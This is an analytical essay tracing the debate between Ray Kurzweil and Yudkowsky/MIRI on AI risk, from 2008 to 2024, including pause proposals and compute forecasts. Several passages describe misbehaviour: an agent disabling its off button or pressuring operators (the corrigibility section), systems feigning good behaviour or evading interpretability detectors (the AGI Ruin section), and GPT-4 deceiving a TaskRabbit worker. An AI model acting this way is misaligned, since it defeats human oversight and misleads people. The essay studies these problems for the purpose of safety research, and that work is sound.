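He set out the corrected view in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. It opens with a warning that people conclude too early that they understand AI. He calls one common mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, but the future would be full of them only if it also wanted to build them. Predictions that AI will cure every disease, or that it will exterminate people, likewise omit a necessary premise about what the machine wants, which depends on how somebody builds it.

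Builders can go wrong in two ways. One is philosophical failure, in which the AI does what they asked but they asked for the wrong thing. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who built an AI before Copernicus. It could still discover that the Earth goes round the Sun if they had given it sound methods of inference. But if programmers tell an AI to establish communism because they think communism makes people happy, it will keep doing so even after evidence shows that they were mistaken, because they never gave it the goal of making people happy.

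In a technical failure, the AI does something other than what its builders thought they had specified. Yudkowsky's example came from Bill Hibbard, who later criticized Kurzweil for neglecting the dangers of AI. Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognize happiness in people's faces and voices, then making that happiness the machines' basic goal. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The training would look as though it had worked in the laboratory, because a weak AI can only get smiles by pleasing people, but a powerful AI could manufacture them.

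The chapter also sorts strategies for reducing risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent and money, a majoritarian strategy needs most people or most countries, and a unanimous strategy fails if even a few defect. Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies unworkable, including halting a dangerous technology. He saw building a friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one as a local strategy that would also help with every other danger, which is why the title calls AI a positive factor. In 2008 he rejected a worldwide halt for much the same reason that Kurzweil had given Bill Joy.

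### Kurzweil's reply to the new worriers

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about these dangers. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also issued public warnings that year. Kurzweil answered with the essay *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, which TIME published on 19 December.

Kurzweil did not dismiss the danger, but he pointed out that AI would not be the first threat to humanity's existence, and recalled sheltering under his school desk during civil defence drills in the 1950s. In films, he said, one or two groups fight over "the AI", but in reality one or two billion people already had it in their hands. He also argued that violence had declined over the centuries and that there was time to prepare, because he expected human-level AI in 2029 and most of the field expected it later.

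Kurzweil's main precedent was biotechnology. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to agree on guidelines for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. He said there had been no significant problems in the 39 years since. He suggested similar guidelines for AI, with a defined mission for each program and encrypted safeguards against unauthorized use. But he ultimately relied on his 2005 answer, that the best protection was a better human society.

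These are reasonable precautions against people who misuse AI, but they do much less about Bostrom's worry that a system might have the wrong goals even if everyone involved meant well. If a billion phones run the same model, a flaw in its goals is in all of them. The biologists at Asilomar could also physically contain their experiments, but nobody in 2014 knew what the equivalent was for a machine that could outthink the people guarding it.

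In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference for AI researchers at the same Asilomar centre, and Kurzweil took part. The conference produced 23 principles, including one that AI systems that improve themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures. The principles are not binding, and they cover what researchers should achieve but not how.

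Kurzweil and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether people would merge with machines in time to matter. When Horgan asked in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* how his view differed from Kurzweil's, Yudkowsky repeated his earlier point about Moore's law and added that merging was an unlikely route to the first superhuman intelligence. As an analogy, he said that it took a century after the first cars before engineers could begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, and a car would still be faster.

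The blogger Tim Urban mapped the dispute in a two-part essay on Wait But Why in January 2015. He put Kurzweil in "Confident Corner", and Bostrom and Yudkowsky on "Anxious Avenue". Urban used Kurzweil's exponential curves to argue that superintelligence might arrive soon, then used Bostrom's arguments to ask whether anyone would survive it. In his account, the camps agreed about most of the story up to the ending. He distinguished Anxious Avenue from "Panicked Prairie" and "Hopeless Hills", and said its residents thought extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were both plausible.

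### Soares and the shutdown problem

Soares was gloomier than Urban's map suggests. In 2014, the year he left Google for MIRI, the Financial Times reported that he saw only a 5 per cent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate later rose above 10 per cent, after a conference in Puerto Rico where the spirit of cooperation impressed him. It fell again as the politics deteriorated and he decided that some of the important people at the conference understood less than he had thought.

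Soares became MIRI's executive director in 2015, two years after the institute shifted from public outreach to mathematics, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI's researchers thought nobody could align a powerful agent without understanding how an ideal agent would reason. They worked on questions such as how a mind should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

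In the 2014 paper *Corrigibility*, Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues asked how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. Suppose a robot gets 100 points for finishing its task and none for shutting down, and there is a 10 per cent chance that its operators will press the off button. Its expected score is 90 if it leaves the button working and 99 if it disables the button at a loss of 1 point, so it disables the button. If its designers instead awarded 150 points for shutting down, the robot would press the button itself or frighten the operators into pressing it.

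An obvious fix is to make the two outcomes equal. Whenever the operators press the button, the software gives the robot the score it would otherwise have expected. Shutting down and carrying on are then both worth 100, so the robot has no reason to block the button or to press it. But the designers wanted a robot that cared about staying under control, and this one also has no reason to keep the button working. If it builds a second robot to help with the task, it has no reason to give that one an off button.

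MIRI never found a formula that did better, but it published respected work on the other questions, including a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. In 2017 it started a new line of research, most of which it kept private, and at the end of 2020 it announced that this research had largely failed. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it the institute's main work.

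### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI, called "Death With Dignity". He wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment but at least knew that it hadn't, and he expected no better from the rest of the field. He wrote that Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, might one day enable someone at a laboratory to warn that a system seemed to be planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know. The laboratory would go ahead because the warning was uncertain and rivals were close behind. Yudkowsky predicted that if the most careful laboratories stopped anyway, a less careful one would destroy the world about a year later.

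He suggested measuring effort by its effect on the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, where the odds are the probability of surviving divided by the probability of dying. A project that raises the chance of survival from 50 to 67 per cent doubles the odds, from 1:1 to 2:1. A project that raises it from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent almost exactly doubles them too, so each earns one "bit" of dignity. The second gain is only a tenth of a percentage point, but about ten such doublings would raise the chance of survival from 0.1 per cent to 50.

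This was meant to keep people working without false hope. Yudkowsky particularly wanted to discourage people from assuming a plan will work on the grounds that everyone dies otherwise. People rarely stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes three independent ones, each with a 10 per cent chance of being true, is planning for a situation that has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring. He also ruled out lying to the public and doing anything drastic or unethical in desperation, because such schemes wouldn't work and would destroy the trust that people would need if an unexpected opportunity came.

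*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on the same forum, accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximize the log odds of survival. It objected that the phrase "die with dignity" was depressing, and that depressed people do worse work. In card games, a player's "outs" are the cards that could still win a losing hand, so "play to your outs" means focusing on the remaining ways to win.

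Because of the date, readers argued about how much of the post was a joke. TIME (2023) reported it as a real change of mission and an admission of defeat, citing as evidence that MIRI didn't match its employees' retirement contributions. The spokesperson explained that AI would disrupt the future "for worse or for better", which is not a prediction that everyone will die. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, a colleague had already said that the title was a joke, as was an answer near the end that pretended the rest was one. The colleague said the pessimism was sincere, but MIRI had not given up and did not require its staff to agree. The colleague had surveyed MIRI's researchers a year earlier, and the only five who replied put the risk of AI ruining the future at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent.

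### The reasons in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky gave the fuller technical case on 5 June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 numbered points. He said he would accept a powerful AI that did something decisive for the world's safety if it had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible, and guessed that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, he thought they would need decades of trial and error, which he did not expect them to get.

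He wrote that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try". Developers correct a model by watching it fail and adjusting it, which they cannot do if the failure kills everyone. They have to train the system while it is too weak to be dangerous and hope that its good behaviour carries over once it is strong, but some problems may not appear until then. A system has to be fairly sophisticated before it can deliberately appear well behaved, and any problem that emerges after that will be hard to see.

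Yudkowsky saw two approaches to alignment and thought both would fail. Developers could build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, and then let it run without supervision, but he thought that target was too complicated to hit on the first try. Or they could build a corrigible AI, which doesn't share all human goals but accepts correction. MIRI's failed search for a shutdown formula was part of the work on this second approach. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, so Yudkowsky compared corrigibility to teaching a machine arithmetic while insisting that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might make the machine give that answer on familiar problems, but on new ones the rest of what it knows about addition would tend to lead it away from that answer.

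Reading the model's internal workings would not be enough either. Finding out that a system is planning murder doesn't tell anyone how to build one that isn't. If developers train the system until their detector stops finding bad thoughts, they are training it partly to have fewer bad thoughts and partly to have ones the detector misses.

Developers could stay safe by building only weak systems, but other people would go on to build strong ones. Yudkowsky estimated that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others would be able to. So the first developer would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that stopped the rest. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. He said he didn't advocate this and had chosen it to show roughly how much power such an act would require. He thought that any AI capable of it would be inherently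 dangerous, and that no safe, weak system could do anything comparable.

The last part of the list is about the people working on the problem. Yudkowsky thought that most safety researchers chose questions where they could expect to publish a success, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. No organization had a plan that he couldn't immediately find holes in.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yudkowsky had credited with at least trying for foundational ideas, replied two weeks later with a list of agreements and disagreements. He agreed that people might have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but objected that Yudkowsky treated this as meaning they could learn nothing from earlier failures. He also expected AI systems to help with alignment research before they became able to take over, and thought that checking an idea is usually much easier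 than coming up with it.

Christiano is right that these are separate claims, and Yudkowsky conceded that weaker systems would yield plenty of information. They disagreed about how much of it would still apply to a far more capable system. At MIRI, a small group of mathematicians failed to find a clean formula for an agent that accepts shutdown. That is some evidence that the problem is hard, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, since the group had mostly studied idealized agents rather than trained neural networks.

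*AGI Ruin* says little about stopping AGI development. Yudkowsky wrote that people couldn't just decide not to build AGI, because the chips were everywhere and the algorithms kept improving. He argued that if all the major developers held back, they would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. By 2024 MIRI expected to put policy and public communication ahead of research.

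## 2023: the call for a six-month pause and Kurzweil's refusal to sign

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nine months after Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin*. Within weeks, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky had both declined to sign an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful. Kurzweil declined because he thought a pause would sacrifice too much, and Yudkowsky because he thought the proposed six months was far too short.

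### What the signatories wanted

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March. It reached the press on 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported the first signatures in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The letter later passed 31,000 signatures. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other AI experts.

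The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories couldn't arrange it quickly. Laboratories could keep selling the systems they already had, and most AI research could continue. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent experts to oversee. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

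GPT-4's success at many different tasks prompted the letter. The institute cited OpenAI's technical report and the paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks. It also cited a test in which GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Meanwhile, the laboratories were racing to build stronger models. OpenAI had written that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and the signatories replied that this point had come.

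No major laboratory agreed to pause. Fortune (2023) reported that Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google, where Kurzweil worked, supported regulation but did not endorse a moratorium.

### Kurzweil's three reasons

In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained in two paragraphs why he had not signed. He wrote the statement in April, and Singularity Group, which he co-founded, issued it on 9 May as *Statement from Ray Kurzweil, Inventor, Best-Selling Author and Futurist* (2023).

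Kurzweil called the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" "too vague to be practical". He saw "a serious coordination problem", because those who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that didn't. He also thought AI offered tremendous benefits in medicine, education, renewable energy and many other fields, and he wanted to deal with the signatories' concerns "in a more tailored way" that would not delay work in these fields. He did not dismiss the danger, and cited his part in the 2017 Asilomar conference as proof that he took safety seriously.

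Kurzweil was right that the wording was vague. A model may be better than GPT-4 at mathematics but worse at translation, and developers can't be sure what a model can do until they have trained it. But the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), posted on 31 March, had already proposed using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for the model's power and pausing every run above some threshold.

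Engineers usually estimate that computation as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer knows both numbers before training starts, so a regulator could ask for them in advance. OpenAI had not disclosed the figure for GPT-4, so either the company would have had to disclose it or somebody would have had to choose a threshold without it.

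A threshold of this kind measures how much computation goes into a model, not how dangerous the model is. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a developer would still need 71 per cent as much after six months, so a fixed threshold would work tolerably well. After five years the developer would need only 3 per cent, and training runs below the threshold could produce models far beyond GPT-4. The threshold therefore answers Kurzweil's objection to a six-month pause, but a long pause would need a threshold that falls over time. Kurzweil had little reason to reject computation as a rough measure, since he had used it for decades to forecast when machines would match people.

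His second reason, which he had also used against Bill Joy, counts against a laboratory or country pausing alone, but the signatories had asked for a pause that all the important developers joined and outsiders could verify. Whether verification is enough depends on what each developer wants. Suppose two laboratories each score 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, and a laboratory that pauses while the other races scores 0. If racing while the other pauses scores 2, each laboratory prefers to pause as long as it can see that the other has done so. If racing while the other pauses scores 4, each prefers to race whatever the other does, and both will pause only if racing carries a penalty of more than 1.

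The institute believed that the laboratories wanted to pause but felt pressure from competitors, though it offered little evidence for this. If it was wrong, a government could still penalize companies in its own country for continuing, and the signatories had asked for government action as a fallback. They had no such fallback for competition between countries, where Kurzweil's objection is strongest. The institute replied that few developers could train such large models and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. That is plausible for a six-month pause but not for a ten-year one. Kurzweil did not say whether he would support a pause that every country joined.

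The institute also cited the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, which Kurzweil had used in 2014 as his main precedent for making AI safe. According to the institute, scientists had paused their experiments before the meeting and agreed there on rules for resuming them.

Kurzweil's third reason overstates what the pause would have stopped. Hospitals could have kept using AI, and researchers could have trained new models for drug design as long as they stayed below the limit. The pause would have delayed whatever the next generation of large models would have contributed by six months. That could still have done serious harm if those models would have saved lives. But Kurzweil lists only AI's benefits, and a delay is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by enough. He doesn't estimate that chance. He also doesn't describe his more tailored measures, so nobody can tell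 whether they would make AI as safe as a pause would.

A better objection is that a six-month pause might not make anyone safer, in which case even a small sacrifice would be wasted. Yudkowsky largely agreed.

### Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite stop

Yudkowsky responded in TIME on 29 March. He respected the people who had signed and thought a six-month moratorium was better than none, but he wouldn't sign because, in his view, the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. Soares may have signed, since *Nate Soares*, a wiki page that reproduces a list of links about AI, names him among the signatories.

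The signatories had written about AI that competes with people, but Yudkowsky was more worried about AI that surpasses them. He thought a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing. He wrote that researchers had taken more than sixty years to reach the abilities of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, or about thirty years, compared with six months for the proposed pause.

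Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, track every GPU sold, and limit the computation anyone could use to train a model. They would lower the limit as algorithms improved, because a fixed limit would become less effective. Yudkowsky was willing to consider an exception for AI trained only on problems in biology, if it never learned to talk or plan. This would have preserved some of the medical research Kurzweil cared about, but Yudkowsky would have dropped the exception if it complicated the agreement.

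Yudkowsky's most controversial proposal was about enforcement. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large GPU cluster, the members should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that they should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

Some people took this as a proposal to use nuclear weapons. In notes added on 30 and 31 March, Yudkowsky said that he meant conventional strikes, even against a nuclear-armed country that threatened to retaliate. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He argued that all law rests on force, and that it was more honest to say so than to hide what a treaty entails. He conceded that attacking a country that had never signed would be extraordinary, since most treaties bind only their members. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

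Yudkowsky proposed using the threat of force to solve the coordination problem. He still thought, as he had in 2008, that a halt was impossible if every country had to join voluntarily. But a coalition strong enough to stop outsiders would need the consent of only enough major powers. He didn't expect this to happen either, and wrote that he expected everyone to die. His "tiny flash of hope" came from friends who told him that people outside the industry, when they first heard about the danger, tended to say that maybe nobody should build such an AI.

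Members of the Effective Altruism Forum argued about the airstrikes in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One of them, David Mathers, objected that bombing a country that had never joined a treaty did not count as enforcing it. Another replied that a country openly making biological weapons could expect to face force even if it had never signed the Biological Weapons Convention. A third pointed out that neither the Osirak raid nor Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria had led to war. Another member noted that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The two attacks are therefore little guide to Yudkowsky's hardest case, a strike on a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

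Another member thought the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99 per cent, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20. The line is not that simple. Let *p* be the chance that the data centre would kill everyone if left alone, *w* the chance that bombing it starts a nuclear war, and *d* the share of humanity killed in that war. If the strike removes the danger, and only people now alive count, it saves lives on average when

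*p* > *wd*

If *w* is 10 per cent and the war would kill half of humanity, the strike is worthwhile when *p* is above 5 per cent. If *w* is 60 per cent, *p* has to be above 30 per cent. Someone who estimates *p* at 20 per cent should therefore support the strike in the first case and oppose it in the second. But *p* is the risk from a single data centre, which may be much smaller than the risk from AI in general. A government that loses one data centre may also build the next underground.

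### Kurzweil signs the statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticized the March letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

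The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also include Kurzweil, listed with his job at Google. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organizers confirmed signatories by email or personal contact.

Kurzweil's signature makes it hard to read his earlier refusal as a denial that AI could cause human extinction. It doesn't show how likely he thought extinction was, because the sentence he signed gives no probability. That sentence also recommends no particular action, so supporters of voluntary guidelines and supporters of a worldwide halt could both sign it. But his signature makes his third reason for rejecting the pause look incomplete. If he considered extinction as urgent a problem as nuclear war, he needed to explain why a pause would not reduce the risk enough to justify delaying the benefits.

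### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI changed its strategy during 2023 and explained why in January 2024. Malo Bourgon, who had succeeded Soares as head of MIRI, wrote in MIRI (2024) that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's main aim was now to increase the chance of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

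MIRI had become more pessimistic about research and slightly more hopeful about politics. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in a poll that autumn its researchers' median estimate was nine years until AGI. But Yudkowsky's article had been the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and hundreds of experts had signed the statement on extinction. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", their estimated probability that AI leads to catastrophe. MIRI still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but considered its other options worse.

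Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was still MIRI's main strength in the medium and long term, and that technical work on safety standards would do more to persuade regulators and laboratories than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader questioned the pessimism, estimating that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment and that many of them had started from similar assumptions. The reader therefore thought their failure was weak evidence that nobody could succeed.

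Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to Kurzweil than their demand for a halt suggests. According to another footnote, MIRI would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never built superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should first make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by uploading their minds to computers, and then have these more capable people solve alignment before anyone built superintelligence. Kurzweil also wanted people to become more intelligent, but he was content for superintelligent AI to come first.

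In its communications strategy of 29 May 2024, MIRI (2024) gave its objective as "Shut it Down". It wanted to convince the major powers to end the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares made that case to general readers in their 2025 book.

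## 2024: Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 and merger by 2045

Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer* less than a month after MIRI announced "Shut it Down" as its objective. He kept the predictions from his 2005 book that AI would reach human level by 2029 and that the Singularity, in which people merge with AI, would come by 2045. By 2024 many forecasters had moved their own estimates for human-level AI close to 2029. The 2045 date is much harder to defend, because his 2005 method no longer gives that date when applied to the new book's computing figures, and because the merger needs a brain interface far beyond any that exists.

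### What a dollar of computing buys

Kurzweil's main evidence is still a graph of how many calculations per second a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. According to the essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), his data run from Konrad Zuse's Z2 computer in 1939 to Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip, in 2023. In his 2024 TED talk, *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, Kurzweil put the figure at 0.000007 for 1939 and 130 billion for a Google computer.

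The second of those numbers is about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ times the first, so computing power per dollar doubled 54 times in 84 years, or once every 18.7 months. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blog review by a programmer who spent much of his career making code run faster, leaves out the machines at either end of the graph and gets 18.4 months.

In the book, Kurzweil says the doubling takes about sixteen months, which matches the more recent part of the record. He reports that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in eighteen years, or one every sixteen months. (He is less careful with the total. On Science Friday, a radio programme, he gave the latest figure as 135 billion and called it a 75-quadrillionfold increase since 1939. It is about 19 quadrillion. The larger number roughly fits a newer Nvidia chip that he mentioned at TED.)

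A doubling time of sixteen months is fast, but slower than Kurzweil once predicted. In his 2001 formula, a double exponential, the doubling time shrinks over time. The formula implies that computing per dollar would increase about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, twenty times the increase he now reports. For 2023 it gives about 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000, some eighty times the actual figure of 1.3 × 10¹⁴, ignoring inflation. *Halfway to the Singularity* makes the same comparison and points out that Kurzweil no longer gives numbers for the curve's future. The exponential trend is still remarkably long, but it lacks the second exponential that he had relied on for his later dates.

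Other people's figures mostly support the trend. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that the cost of computation had continued to fall rapidly, even allowing for new types of chip and cloud computing, though the fall had slowed since the mid-2010s. Anyone extending the curve to 2045 needs to account for that slowdown.

There is also some doubt about chip prices and about what counts as a calculation. Google rents out its TPUs instead of selling them, so any price for one is an estimate. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, a LessWrong post, puts the TPU v5e at $4,730, or 83 billion operations per second per dollar. It gives Nvidia's H100 chip 129 billion with 8-bit numbers but only 65 billion with 16-bit numbers, because a chip can do about twice as many calculations when the numbers have half as many bits. An error of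 this size hardly affects the long-run trend. Halving the last figure in the series removes one of 54 doublings and lengthens the average doubling time by less than two weeks.

### A smaller brain and an unchanged date

In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that a computer would need 10¹⁶ calculations per second to match the human brain. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he uses 10¹⁴, in line with lower estimates he had already acknowledged in 2005. He adds that if 10¹⁴ is too low, later computers will be able to simulate the protein activity inside every neuron.

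With this revision, $1,000 did buy a brain's worth of computing in about 2023, as Kurzweil's 2001 formula predicted. But that formula used a brain estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶. His hardware forecast was about eighty times too high, and the cut in his brain estimate almost exactly offsets that error. If he had kept his 2005 estimate, the sixteen-month trend would mean that $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing in about 2031. The lower estimate may still be the better one, since nobody knows how much of what happens inside a neuron matters for thought.

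The hardware trend still does not support Kurzweil's date of 2045. He based that date partly on the assumption that the computing capacity people add each year would have to be a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* calls a guess. *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that he never explained why it should be a billion and not a million or a trillion. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the amount $1,000 buys keeps doubling every sixteen months from 2023, it will be about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ in 2045. At that rate, a world spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would add about 12,000 times the capacity of ten billion brains each year, even on the lower brain estimate. It would reach a billion times in about 2067.

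Spending could also grow, which would bring the date forward. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites Martin Hilbert and Priscila López's estimate that the world's total computing capacity grew 130-fold between 2000 and 2007, doubling every year. At that pace, starting from a trillion dollars' worth of 2023 hardware, the world would pass Kurzweil's threshold in about 2056. A seven-year trend from the era of desktop computers is weak evidence, but even this generous assumption gives a date about a decade after 2045.

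In 2024 Kurzweil describes the Singularity differently, as the point when people have expanded their own minds millions of times over. This requires much less computing power than his earlier definition. A million brains' worth of computing is 10²⁰ calculations per second, which would cost about $8,000 in 2045 if the trend holds. The computers might well be cheap enough, so the date now depends mainly on whether anyone can connect them to a brain.

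### Why Kurzweil takes language models as confirmation

Kurzweil describes the history of AI as a contest between two ways of building it. In the symbolic approach, programmers write down the rules that an expert would follow. MYCIN, a 1970s program of this kind for diagnosing infections, did at least as well as human doctors in a 1979 comparison. But rules interact, and a program with *n* rules has 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations of them, which is 31 for five rules and 1,023 for ten. Even if only a tiny fraction of the combinations cause trouble, eventually each rule added to fix one mistake introduces more than one new mistake. Kurzweil calls this the complexity ceiling.

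The other approach, connectionism, led to today's neural networks. Kurzweil saw an early one in 1964, when he visited Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell as a high school student. Rosenblatt's Perceptron could recognize printed letters even when Kurzweil covered part of them, but it failed when he changed their size or font. In 1969 Seymour Papert and Marvin Minsky, who had taught Kurzweil at MIT, proved that a single-layer network could not do certain simple tasks.

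One such task is to fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. A Perceptron unit multiplies the inputs by weights *a* and *b*, adds the results, and fires if the total is above a threshold *T*. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so *T* cannot be negative. It must fire when either input is on alone, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *T*. Since *T* is not negative, *a* + *b* is also greater than *T*, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on, whatever the weights. Adding a second layer solves the problem, because one unit can detect "at least one", another can detect "both", and a third can fire when the first unit fires and the second does not.

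Rosenblatt had told Kurzweil in 1964 that more layers would overcome the Perceptron's weaknesses, but he died in 1971 without testing the idea. Networks with many layers needed more data and computing power than researchers could afford. Kurzweil calculates that the computing power a dollar bought rose by a factor of 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016. He thinks this is why neural networks suddenly started to work in the 2010s, decades after people had thought of them, and he sees language models as the latest result. In the 1990s he had argued, against Minsky, that AI mainly needed more computation rather than better algorithms.

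He was largely right about that, but it is less clear that the law of accelerating returns explains why, since cheaper hardware was only one of the things that changed. Kurzweil treats the transformer, a network design published in 2017, as a major breakthrough. He also reports that corporate investment in AI grew thirteenfold in ten years, to $189 billion in 2022. Companies can't keep increasing their spending at that rate indefinitely, so AI progress could slow even if the price of computing keeps falling on schedule.

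Kurzweil also points out that experts have badly misjudged the pace of AI progress. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an MIT specialist in AI and the brain, thought machines were at least twenty years from describing what was in a picture. The following month, Google demonstrated a system that could do it. Kurzweil's explanation is that people consider an ability uniquely human until a machine has it, and then stop being impressed.

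### What has to happen by 2029

The best-known test of the 2029 date is Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 but never specified how to run it, and a version with short conversations and careless judges proves little. Kurzweil says he and Kapor agreed on much harder rules than others have used.

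He also expects that by the time a program has the common sense to pass the test, it will be far better than the best humans in most fields and will have to hide this. A program that instantly solved any mathematical problem would give itself away. The bet therefore depends on acting as well as intelligence. A machine that could do the work of every scientist in the world could still fail because it was bad at pretending to be slow, and Kapor would then win even though Kurzweil had been right about machine intelligence.

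Kurzweil also describes the AI of 2029 as surpassing people in most respects. In an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he said the best humans might stay ahead for a few more years in skills such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays or producing deep new philosophical ideas. In the book, he writes that AI was still poor at remembering the context of a long exchange, using common sense and interacting socially. He thinks the most important ability AI had yet to gain was writing its own software, because this would let it improve itself.

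How Kurzweil arrived at 2029 is hard to trace. At TED, he said that in 1999 he had estimated that AGI would need about a trillion calculations per second, and had then extrapolated from the graph. A trillion is only a hundredth of his current estimate for a single brain. If he meant a trillion per dollar, the sixteen-month trend reaches that level in about 2027, which roughly fits his date. Either way, he assumed that suitable software would arrive at about the same time as the hardware, and so far it more or less has.

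Experts once thought Kurzweil's 2029 forecast was wildly optimistic. He recalls a Stanford conference, called to discuss his prediction, where the average estimate was a hundred years. A 2018 survey of AI experts still pointed to about 2060. When he began drafting the book, the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus was somewhere in the 2040s or 2050s. It reached 2029 in May 2022 and later fell as far as 2026, which Kurzweil observes technically put him among the slow forecasters. Metaculus's list of questions for July 2026 shows August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the more strictly defined "first general AI system", with Kurzweil's date between the two.

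That is an impressive outcome for a prediction made in 1999, but it doesn't prove him right, since forecasters who all watch the same new models can all be wrong together. The four-year gap between the two Metaculus questions shows how much depends on the definition of human-level AI. Kurzweil's date would be slightly late under a loose definition and slightly early under a strict one.

### Marking his old predictions

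Kurzweil often cites his forecasting record as a reason to trust his dates. In 2010 he put his accuracy at 86 per cent, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

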